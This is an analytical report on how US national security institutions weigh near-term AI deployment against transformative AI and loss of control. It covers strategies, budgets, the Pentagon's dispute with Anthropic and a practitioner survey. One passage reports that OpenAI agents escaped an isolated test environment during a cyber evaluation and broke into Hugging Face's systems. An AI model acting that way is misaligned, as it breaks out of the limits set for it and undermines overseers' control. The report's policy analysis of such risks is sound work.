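# How national security communities think about transformative AI compared with near-term AI deployment

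## What the two views of AI are and who holds them

A national security community consists of the officials, officers, intelligence staff, legislators on defence committees and closely linked analysts who make or shape a country's security policy. Its members ask two kinds of question about artificial intelligence. A defence official may want to know whether a language model can sort intelligence reports on a classified network this year. The answer depends on whether the network has enough computing power, who may approve the model for secret material, and how often the model misfiles an important report. A researcher who studies advanced AI may ask what happens if, five years from now, AI can do all the work of the analyst who reads those reports.

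The official is asking about near-term deployment, the use of existing or nearly finished AI systems in military, intelligence and office work. The researcher is asking about systems that nobody has built yet. People who make long-term AI risk arguments also contend that future, more capable AI could cause catastrophe, above all by escaping human control, and that governments should act beforehand.

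Both questions have reached senior levels in Washington. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military, had raised the other question with a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million computer programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of the trade. Their positions overlap, though. Mitre also urged the government to put current AI into operators' hands and let them experiment, and the president's memorandum includes a passage on research into keeping AI systems controllable.

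### The terms, and why they matter for policy

Transformative AI is AI, whatever its design, whose effects on society and power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, a system with one narrow skill could meet it if that skill had large enough consequences, while a highly capable system that nobody used would not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by ability, as AI that performs at human level across nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of them. The term is easy to confuse with "Super Intelligence", the label that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) introduced in September for everything the federal government used to call AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term implies no fixed level of ability.

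AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors let each author choose a definition and found that most included valuable tasks, performance at or above human level, a general scope and some autonomy. Those shared elements leave open how many tasks the AI must do, how much autonomy it needs and which humans it must match. Mitre's hypothetical programmers match the best 1 percent. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the RAND volume, used a different standard when he forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer. If an official hears "AGI by 2027" from one expert and "AGI in the 2030s" from another, the forecasts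 may differ only because the experts define AGI differently. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a Center Square commentary carried by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for dropping the term because it is vague and paying attention to deployment and adoption instead.

Congress has put AGI into law without defining it. The annual defence act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but leaves the definition of AGI to the committee. Its members could treat AGI as a remote prospect if they take it to mean a machine that outdoes every expert at everything, or as something the Pentagon may buy next year if they take it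 to mean software that does most office work. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), would have named the panel the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but the enacted name is the less specific Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

The term "frontier model" raises the same difficulty, with more immediate effect. The president's memorandum requires agencies to obtain frontier models but does not define the term. In a separate executive order of June 2026, the president asked developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. How officials define the term determines which companies receive that request.

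Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or helping to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards around the company's newest model, similarly distinguishes malicious use from unauthorised actions by the model itself. A developer can address malicious use by restricting access and training the model to refuse. Unauthorised actions need different remedies because they can occur without a malicious user, and rules that apply only at the point of sale do not cover actions inside the company before release.

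Security officials are more comfortable thinking about misuse of AI than about loss of control, because only misuse involves an enemy. Analysts have tried to fit loss of control into familiar concepts. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) places it under "indications and warning", the intelligence profession's name for watching for early signs of an attack or crisis. The White House memorandum takes an engineering approach and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A procurement officer can write that into a contract, but it does not settle whether people would keep that ability once the system is much more capable than they are, which someone worried about superintelligence would want to know.

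### Who is in the community

In the memorandum, the White House officially defines the American community, which it calls the "national security enterprise," as the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems or otherwise has a national security role. The president addressed the document to fifteen officials, including the secretary of the treasury and the head of the federal personnel office. The definition excludes legislators and think tanks, although both do much to shape policy.

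The armed services train and equip the forces, and their commanders have to deal with the consequences of whatever a system does in the field. The defence ministry writes policy, buys equipment and oversees test and evaluation, the formal checks that a system works and is safe to field. Many offices have a say, as the membership Congress prescribed for the steering committee shows. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its other members include the deputy heads of the services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief digital and AI officer.

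Intelligence agencies use AI to process the material they collect, and they also study other countries' AI. Under the memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting information on foreign AI technologies, and the National Security Agency helps willing American companies protect their AI from theft, so an agency can be protecting a company whose products it also buys.

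The leader's security staff (in Washington, the national security adviser and the National Security Council staff) coordinate departments, settle disputes between them and help set deadlines, but do not deploy AI systems themselves. Most of the deadlines in this memorandum are 90 or 120 days, much shorter than the period covered by a five-year forecast.

Legislators approve funding, write laws and call witnesses. Congress gave the steering committee until 31 January 2027 to report and set its mandate to end on 31 December 2027. Interest has also spread beyond the defence committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, whose members intend to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response.

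Much of the long-range thinking about AI happens at think tanks, which have no authority to set policy but have time to study such questions. Outside money probably also helps explain this. RAND pays for its work on the geopolitics of AGI partly with gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

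On paper, the people who must field AI systems work on the near-term question, while researchers and a few interested legislators work on the long-term one. In practice, people move between departments. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Among those with government experience, the shares who had served in each department add up to almost 200 percent, which means they had worked in about two departments on average.

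### A claim in three parts

A common account of how these people and organisations deal with advanced AI makes three assertions.

1. Defence and intelligence institutions concentrate on AI systems that exist or nearly exist.
2. They have identifiable reasons for doing so.
3. This concentration limits or reshapes the uptake of long-term AI risk arguments, where uptake means the passage of an argument into an official document, law, office, budget or decision.

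One assertion could be false even if the other is true. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, observed that many of the AI provisions in the 2025 defence act concern current capabilities, while section 1535 concerns future AI. The emphasis on current capabilities fits the first assertion, but section 1535 orders a dozen or more very senior officials to think about AGI, which is hard to call neglect. A list of plausible motives is not enough to support the second assertion. An agency might pass over AGI because its procurement rules leave no room for it or because its leaders think it is a long way off, and only the first reason is institutional.

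The third assertion is the hardest to establish. Officials may fail to act on a warning because their institution is focused on other matters, because they considered the warning and found it unconvincing, or because the president opposed action. These explanations look much the same from outside. Reshaping is also hard to judge, because a warning about AI escaping control might enter policy as a rule about securing computer networks, and whether that counts as success depends on what the person who gave the warning wanted.

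### Belief, action and public statement

Much of the argument about the claim conflates what individuals believe, what institutions do and what officials say in public. An intelligence officer might privately expect human-level AI by 2032, as most of the survey's respondents did, but spend her week on buying current models because her agency has 120 days to speed up those purchases. At a hearing, she would give the agency's position. She would be honest throughout, but an observer who saw only her belief, her work or her testimony would misjudge her. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led much of the Pentagon's early AI work, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the survey, wrote the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. They call the gap between judgment and action the finding that underlies all the others.

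Public wording is probably the weakest guide to what people believe about AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that President Trump told reporters people were calling the renamed technology "bigger than the industrial revolution". That is nearly the definition of transformative AI, but the new name, "Super Intelligence", covers every system the old one did, including ordinary software. A federal employee who now writes "Super Intelligence" is following an instruction, so readers can't infer from the term what the employee expects.

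Each kind of evidence has limits. Budgets show priorities but not beliefs, and they are a poor measure of how much thought an institution gives a subject. A committee that meets four times a year costs very little compared with a contract for data centres, so spending figures will make an institution look less interested in AGI than it may be. Laws and presidential orders show what the government required, but not what anyone then did.

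Surveys show only what their respondents believe, and answering one doesn't commit anyone to a decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and acknowledge that their sample may lean towards people who already think AI is important.

Case histories show the order of events but seldom what caused them. Mitre testified about AGI to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill for an AGI steering committee in July, and Congress enacted a version of it in December. The testimony may have led to the law, but the dates fit equally well if senators already wanted to study AGI and sought a witness.

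### The moving line between present and future

AI capabilities have been moving quickly from "future" to "near-term". The first of Mitre's five problems in March 2025 was a capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it might permit a decisive first strike. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, without a human directing each stage. That is far short of a decisive strike, and the assessment is the developer's own, but part of the hypothetical capability had become a feature of a product that the company was preparing to release.

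OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026. On 7 August, the company said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It designated Astra as Critical 25 days later.

Loss of control has also come to be seen as a less distant problem. Mitre's fourth problem was an AI able to "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment during a cyber evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. It is arguable whether this meets the full definition of loss of control, which also requires that people cannot readily restore their direction of the AI. But security commentators treated the escape as a current problem. The National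 Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), published in August, cites it as a reason for stronger federal oversight now. The practitioners' survey closed on 15 July, before the disclosure, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that many respondents had already revised their own predictions in the preceding months.

Under section 1535, Congress gave the committee responsibility for AI more advanced than any that exists. When a new release makes a capability available, responsibility for it therefore moves from the committee to the people who buy and test equipment. For example, an official who treated autonomous hacking as a matter for long-range planning in January 2026 would, by September, have been asking which of her colleagues should get access to it. A complaint that the Pentagon ignores future AI therefore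 needs a date and a named capability before anyone can check it.

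## What US defence strategies, budgets and deployments give priority to

The Pentagon received formal advice about AGI as early as January 2017, in a report called *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. It was written by JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the department since 1960. JASON described AGI as a small field that received more public attention than its results justified. The group traced the talk of AI as an existential threat to dire predictions about that one field, and reported that most computer scientists thought such talk uninformed. It advised the department to keep AGI research modest and to spend more on AI that helps people do their jobs. It was more concerned that neural networks, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, were hard to test, explain and maintain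 to military standards.

This was a fair description of the field in 2017, but it was soon out of date. That June, a team at Google published the transformer, the design that underlies today's large language models. By then the Pentagon was already moving in the practical direction JASON favoured. In April, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, had set up Project Maven to have software pick out objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage.

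Work later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In its *Final Report* (2021) the commission urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that ordinary staff would have the training, data and computing power to use AI in their daily work. It also urged the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by then. The commissioners discussed more general AI briefly but seriously. They wrote that it could bring sudden leaps in capability, and that the government should monitor progress and invest in keeping AI systems aligned with American goals and values. They used "aligned" in roughly the sense AI researchers give it, five years before the Pentagon used "alignment" in a much more controversial sentence.

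### What the current administration has ordered

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that the Pentagon automate more of its routine work, build a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and secure priority access to commercial computing power in an emergency. The plan does not use the term AGI, but it recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. It justifies this research on the grounds that engineers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, which makes the models hard to trust where lives are at stake. It also recommends that a government testing centre examine frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan therefore includes some of what people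 worried about advanced AI want, for reasons that a commander fielding a system next year would accept.

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three are for combat. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI, Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes, and Ender's Foundry improves simulation. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant concerns deterrence. The last two are for office work. GenAI.mil gives the department's staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents develops a standard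 way to build and deploy AI agents.

Hegseth gave each project one accountable leader, monthly progress reviews and six months to produce a first demonstration. He also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. Even the strategy's most imaginative passage is about existing AI, with Hegseth asking staff to redesign their procedures as they would have built them "if current AI technology existed when they were created".

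That supports the view that the department concentrates on what it can use now. The 30-day rule complicates this view a little, because a department that can replace its models every month is also better prepared for much stronger ones, whether or not anyone there has predicted them. But this preparation is narrow, because it gets a new model to users quickly and leaves little time to find out how the model behaves.

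President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 extends the same push to the intelligence agencies. The White House ordered new procurement rules to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. It also ordered a plan for secure computing facilities, an AI test range, a reserve of outside experts, and a training curriculum that covers the current limits of frontier models. The Pentagon had 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and must now review it every year because AI is changing so quickly.

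Trump went further than Hegseth on safety. He required AI systems to be controllable and also "steerable", meaning that people can influence a system's internal workings so that it pursues the goals they set. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Agencies must prioritise research on both properties, and on reliability and robustness, "in fulfillment of mission requirements". Officials also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security work.

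Outside readers disagreed about the memorandum. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and called the language on constitutional rights lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security from the same week and saw the administration turning "more cautious". Each reading has some basis in the text. Trump rescinded a Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance, which had included a list of prohibited uses of AI. He also added duties, absent from the January strategy, to test and control AI systems. Neither reading suggests that he had AGI in mind.

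| Document | AGI or loss of control | What it advises or orders | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON report, January 2017 | Discusses AGI; sceptical of existential threat claims | Modest AGI research; more AI that assists people | None | None |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Brief passage on more general AI and keeping it aligned | Forces and agencies "AI-ready" | 2025 | $8 billion a year for defence AI research, recommended |
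| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Neither term; research on control | Faster adoption; security tests of frontier models | None for the main defence items | None |
| Department of War strategy, January 2026 | Neither term; "imperfect alignment", undefined | Seven projects; newest models within 30 days of release; "any lawful use" contracts | 30 days to six months | No total; draws on the 2025 budget reconciliation law |
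| White House memorandum, June 2026 | Neither term; controllability and steerability required | Rapid purchase from several vendors; new test methods; revised weapons policy | Mostly 90 or 120 days | None; depends on appropriations |

### What "imperfect alignment" means

The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," which looks like an official answer to people who worry about advanced AI. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling commanders to field systems that might pursue the wrong goals.

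The surrounding text suggests a more ordinary meaning. The sentence appears in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", about how quickly the organisation learns and adopts new tools. Just before it, Hegseth calls for staff to measure cycle times and adoption rates, and just after it he orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to track how fast each project deploys. He never defines alignment. Elsewhere in the document he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with other policies, as when he tells the office to check that existing guidance "aligns with the directives laid out in this memorandum". Two paragraphs later he attacks "blockers" and the weighing of "equities", a Washington word for the interests of different offices. In this context, imperfect alignment could easily mean starting before every office has agreed.

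The technical reading also has some support. The document is about AI, and its drafters had presumably met the word in that sense. They also object in a later paragraph to models with ideological "tuning", so they were thinking about how models behave. The bureaucratic reading fits the paragraph better, but the text alone is not enough to settle the question, so the sentence is poor evidence that the Pentagon has considered the alignment problem and dismissed it.

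Hegseth lists test and evaluation and certification among the areas where staff must remove blockers, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law. Whichever sense of alignment he intended, the strategy would make it harder for an engineer to get another month to study a model's odd behaviour. The president later demanded rigorous testing, which is in tension with this approach, and much will depend on how the department reconciles the two.

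### Where the money goes

Budgets offer a check on strategies, since anyone can declare a priority and only some priorities get funds. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion that the press often described as money for AI. CDO Magazine (2025), for example, called it a record investment in "artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy". The senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* used a narrower description, "autonomy and autonomous systems", and gave this breakdown:

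- $9.4 billion for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft
- $1.7 billion for systems that operate on the water
- $1.2 billion for the software that lets the different machines work together
- $734 million for underwater systems
- $210 million for ground vehicles

These add up to a little over $13.2 billion. CDO Magazine lists a further $200 million for AI and automation technologies, which would account for the rest of the $13.4 billion. Seventy percent of the total is for aircraft, some of them remotely operated, so a person on the ground may be flying them. The Navy's share includes three MQ-25s, drones that refuel other aircraft from a carrier. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the total by searching the budget papers for words such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated", so it is less of a single programme than it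 seems. The sum therefore reflects demand for drones much more than interest in frontier models.

The fiscal 2027 request lists autonomous systems and AI separately. According to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Pentagon asks for $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, about four times the previous year's request. It asks for another $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services.

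| Part of the $58.5 billion | Request |
|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing, the "AI Arsenal" | $46.0 billion |
| Putting existing AI into equipment, systems and office work | $6.8 billion |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion |
| Research and development of AI techniques | $2.2 billion |

The summary does not itemise the remaining $1.2 billion or so. Nothing in the list mentions AGI or loss of control. Research on either would most naturally fall under the $2.2 billion for AI techniques, which is less than 4 percent of the total, and the department describes even that as work for "military and business purposes".

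The $46.0 billion is harder to classify. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), officials complain that the department has bought graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, in scattered clusters as needs arose. They propose replacing these with shared facilities, including a "strategic training core", regional centres beside the major military commands and portable units for use in the field. The stated purpose is to meet the department's growing demand for computing power, which is useful for any generation of AI. A training centre would also allow the government to build or adapt powerful models of its own. The facilities could therefore appeal both to officials who expect AGI by 2030 and to those who only want faster logistics software.

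Press accounts give different figures for the project. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reported a request of $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing under the same "AI Arsenal initiative". That may be part of the larger sum, which the department describes as a multi-year investment.

The mandatory request also contains $53.6 billion for what Hegseth calls Drone Dominance. The department would spend $16.9 billion of it to buy unmanned systems and signal demand to industry, $14.4 billion on defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion on supplying drones in places the enemy can attack. Another $4.5 billion would pay for software and control systems that let autonomous machines work together, and $4.3 billion for the people and training to operate them. The seven Pace-Setting Projects, which dominate the January strategy, would get another $500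 million from the mandatory request.

One small office would handle much of the proposed drone spending. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests drones with special operations forces. That is more than 240 times the previous year's figure of $225.9 million. An office that has never spent a billion dollars could hardly spend that much in a year, so the request is better evidence of what the department's leaders want than of what they are about to do.

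Congress may not provide the money. All of the $46.0 billion and most of the drone funding are in a $350 billion request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. About a month before the fiscal year began, CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reported that the House had passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion in reconciliation money for defence, and that the Senate had postponed a vote on its own version, which had the same amount. It added that temporary funding bills would not cover programmes paid for by the previous reconciliation law and would normally bar new programmes. Later in the autumn, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end and that another government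 shutdown was possible on 11 December.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular defence budget. The committee's *Defense, 2027* explains that the programmes need "stable, sustainable, and predictable funding". The list of major investments that opens the committee's summary includes munitions, drones, missile defence and ships, but not AI. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the bill adds $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, a small fraction of the request, and $2 billion for defence against drones. The House committee called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated".

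Legislators, too, seem more willing to pay for weapons than for computing centres, though the bill may fund AI under headings that the summary leaves out. The smaller figures in the regular budget are therefore the safest guide to what the government will spend on AI, but even those are requests until Congress passes a bill.

### What the department has put into use

Project Maven has become the best-known piece of AI in American military use. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is software built mainly by Palantir, a data analysis company. It gathers satellite images, drone video and other reports on one screen, uses AI to mark possible targets, and helps staff pass a chosen target to a unit that can strike it. The $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget request covers Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for coordinating strikes between services. Maven began by sorting video in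 2017 and now supports decisions about what to attack. The department got there by extending one working product at a time, which didn't require anyone involved to have a view on AGI.

GenAI.mil has spread much faster. It is a website that gives staff access to commercial language models, and Hegseth's strategy aims to put it "directly in the hands" of three million people at every level of classification. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, announced that the number of personnel using commercial AI tools had risen from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, calculated that this was roughly 43 percent of a workforce of about 3.5 million. It would be half of the three million people in the strategy. The department has also claimed about 2 million weekly users, which would be a majority of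 staff on either count, although some of the rise from 1.5 million may be due to a different way of measuring use.

The number of users is a poor measure of how important the work is. The examples that officials gave Rogelberg and other reporters are of office work. Michael said that a model could draft a required annual report to Congress in five hours, when staff would have needed 200. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Both officials are responsible for promoting the tools, and nobody has published an independent comparison of the reports. Still, drafting paperwork is a sensible early use, because the department must send Congress many reports and an officer can correct a draft before anyone acts on it.

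In 2025 the Pentagon also moved its chief AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, into the research and engineering arm that Michael heads. Under the January strategy, the office measures the speed of deployment, pursues military services that withhold data and arranges deliveries of new models, and Michael has the power to act on its complaints. A good idea now has to pass fewer officials to get funding, and those officials are responsible for both the pace of adoption and many of the checks on it.

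Those checks were understaffed when the strategy came out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in October, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, that the office had filled three of its 10 authorised positions as of February 2026.

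Ten posts would be few for a department with more than a million AI users, and the three that were filled amount to fewer than one for every two Pace-Setting Projects. The auditors made their count only a month after Hegseth signed the strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused most of the vacancies, and recruitment difficulties may explain some of them. But the finding weakens one defence of the department's priorities, that it neglects distant dangers in order to manage present ones well. The oversight office deals with systems in use today, and in early 2026 the department was fielding those systems much faster than it was hiring people to check how it used them.

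### The dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest public conflict between the Pentagon and an AI developer also concerned existing systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since it was founded. But in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it one of four contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Claude was among the first frontier models to run on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

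Hegseth's January strategy made a dispute with Anthropic likely. It required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In late February, Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to drop its two restrictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that such weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he said the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the entire population.

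Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of doing either thing and that existing law and policy already set the limits. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful orders its product would carry out. A commander cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object partway through, and Anthropic is not an elected body. This is a serious argument, and it would apply equally to a company with worse reasons for its restrictions. Its weakness, as Amodei argued, is that limiting use to what is "lawful" gives little protection where the law has not kept up with the technology.

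On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. That left the company shut out of Pentagon contracts while the second case continued. In May the Pentagon announced operational-use agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

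The June presidential memorandum made the Pentagon's position a rule for all suppliers. The White House named no company, but it ordered agencies to end contracts with firms that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, including when those firms work as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. An exception could allow limited work with a company in Anthropic's position without resolving the dispute.

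Neither side's case depended on AGI. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models make too many mistakes. The affair is therefore not an example of the Pentagon rejecting arguments about long-term AI risk, even though the company that lost its contracts is known for making such arguments.

The settlement the government wants could still matter for more capable systems. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. For a commander, this is a basic precaution. But the developer usually knows a model best and may be the first to notice that it is behaving dangerously. If the developer cannot intervene alone, the agency running the model needs staff who can recognise the problem and act on it. The memorandum's controllability requirement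 gives agencies that duty, and three people in an oversight office will not be enough to carry it out.

### What may be classified

This section draws only on public evidence, which leaves out much of the government's work on AI. Hegseth issued a classified annex with his January strategy and referred to special initiatives in other classified annexes. Trump ordered one too, within 90 days of the June memorandum. He also defined "AI incident response" in the memorandum, but none of the unclassified orders use the term, perhaps because it is used in the annex. The intelligence agencies publish little about their budgets beyond the totals, so the figures above leave out many of the organisations most likely to study foreign progress towards AGI.

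In the mandatory budget request, the Department of War asks for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and explains only that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". That could cover preparations for much more advanced AI or a conventional weapon with a new guidance system. Even if all of it went to preparing for more advanced AI, it would be a little over 2 percent of the $102.5 billion that the department seeks under the same heading, most of which is for drones and computing. However, a secret programme to think about AGI might not show up in these figures, because such work costs little.

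## What national security practitioners say in surveys

The best public evidence of what national security practitioners expect from AI is Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of American practitioners, including people with careers in the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House. Many of them expect human-level AI by 2032 and see a serious chance that humans will lose control of AI. But some of the headline claims about the survey go further than the data, and the people who answered probably take advanced AI more seriously than their colleagues do.

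### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology launched the project in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. That same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The project's name refers to Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The project's web page, *AI Risk Barometer*, presents AGI, superintelligence and a catastrophic loss of control as the subjects of the research, so anyone who looked up the project before replying would have known what it was about.

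Staff sent 350 invitations through professional networks and at the suggestion of earlier respondents, offering $150 for completing a questionnaire of more than 70 questions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it, 16 of them in an interview. About 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors from the National Security Council staff. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting expert predictions, helped design the questionnaire. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Bridget Williams, one of the institute's directors, said at the launch that it had found such people very difficult to reach.

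### When they expect AGI, and whether people could control it

The researchers defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such systems. The median 50 percent date was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents gave a 50 percent date of 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent gave one of 2035 or earlier. The median 90 percent date was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The median forecast for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said that step would never happen.

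Seventeen respondents gave their dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent date earlier than their 50 percent date. The researchers kept the middle date and dropped the other two. This mistake is easy to make on a long form, but it suggests that some respondents had little practice assigning probabilities to future events. The later questions required probabilities that were much harder to estimate.

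Respondents estimated the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends, so few people gave an answer near the median.

The wording may explain part of this spread. In the report, the event is AI operating "outside human control", while the press release also includes the condition that people would have no way to regain control. Two respondents who agree about the technology could reasonably answer 75 percent and 15 percent if the first pictured an agent that gets past its limits for a few days and the second pictured a permanent loss of control.

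Public summaries have confused the result further. Respondents' median probability for the scenario was 33 percent, but the Institute for Security and Technology's press release said that 33 percent of respondents expected it to occur. Mauro records that at the launch Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within a decade, which overstates a median estimate of one in three.

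Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system. 39 percent were confident that they would, 5 percent were very confident, and 39 percent were sceptical. This matters for policy because a government that expects clear warning has less reason to act before it comes. One respondent who expected signals still doubted that anyone would be ready for what followed.

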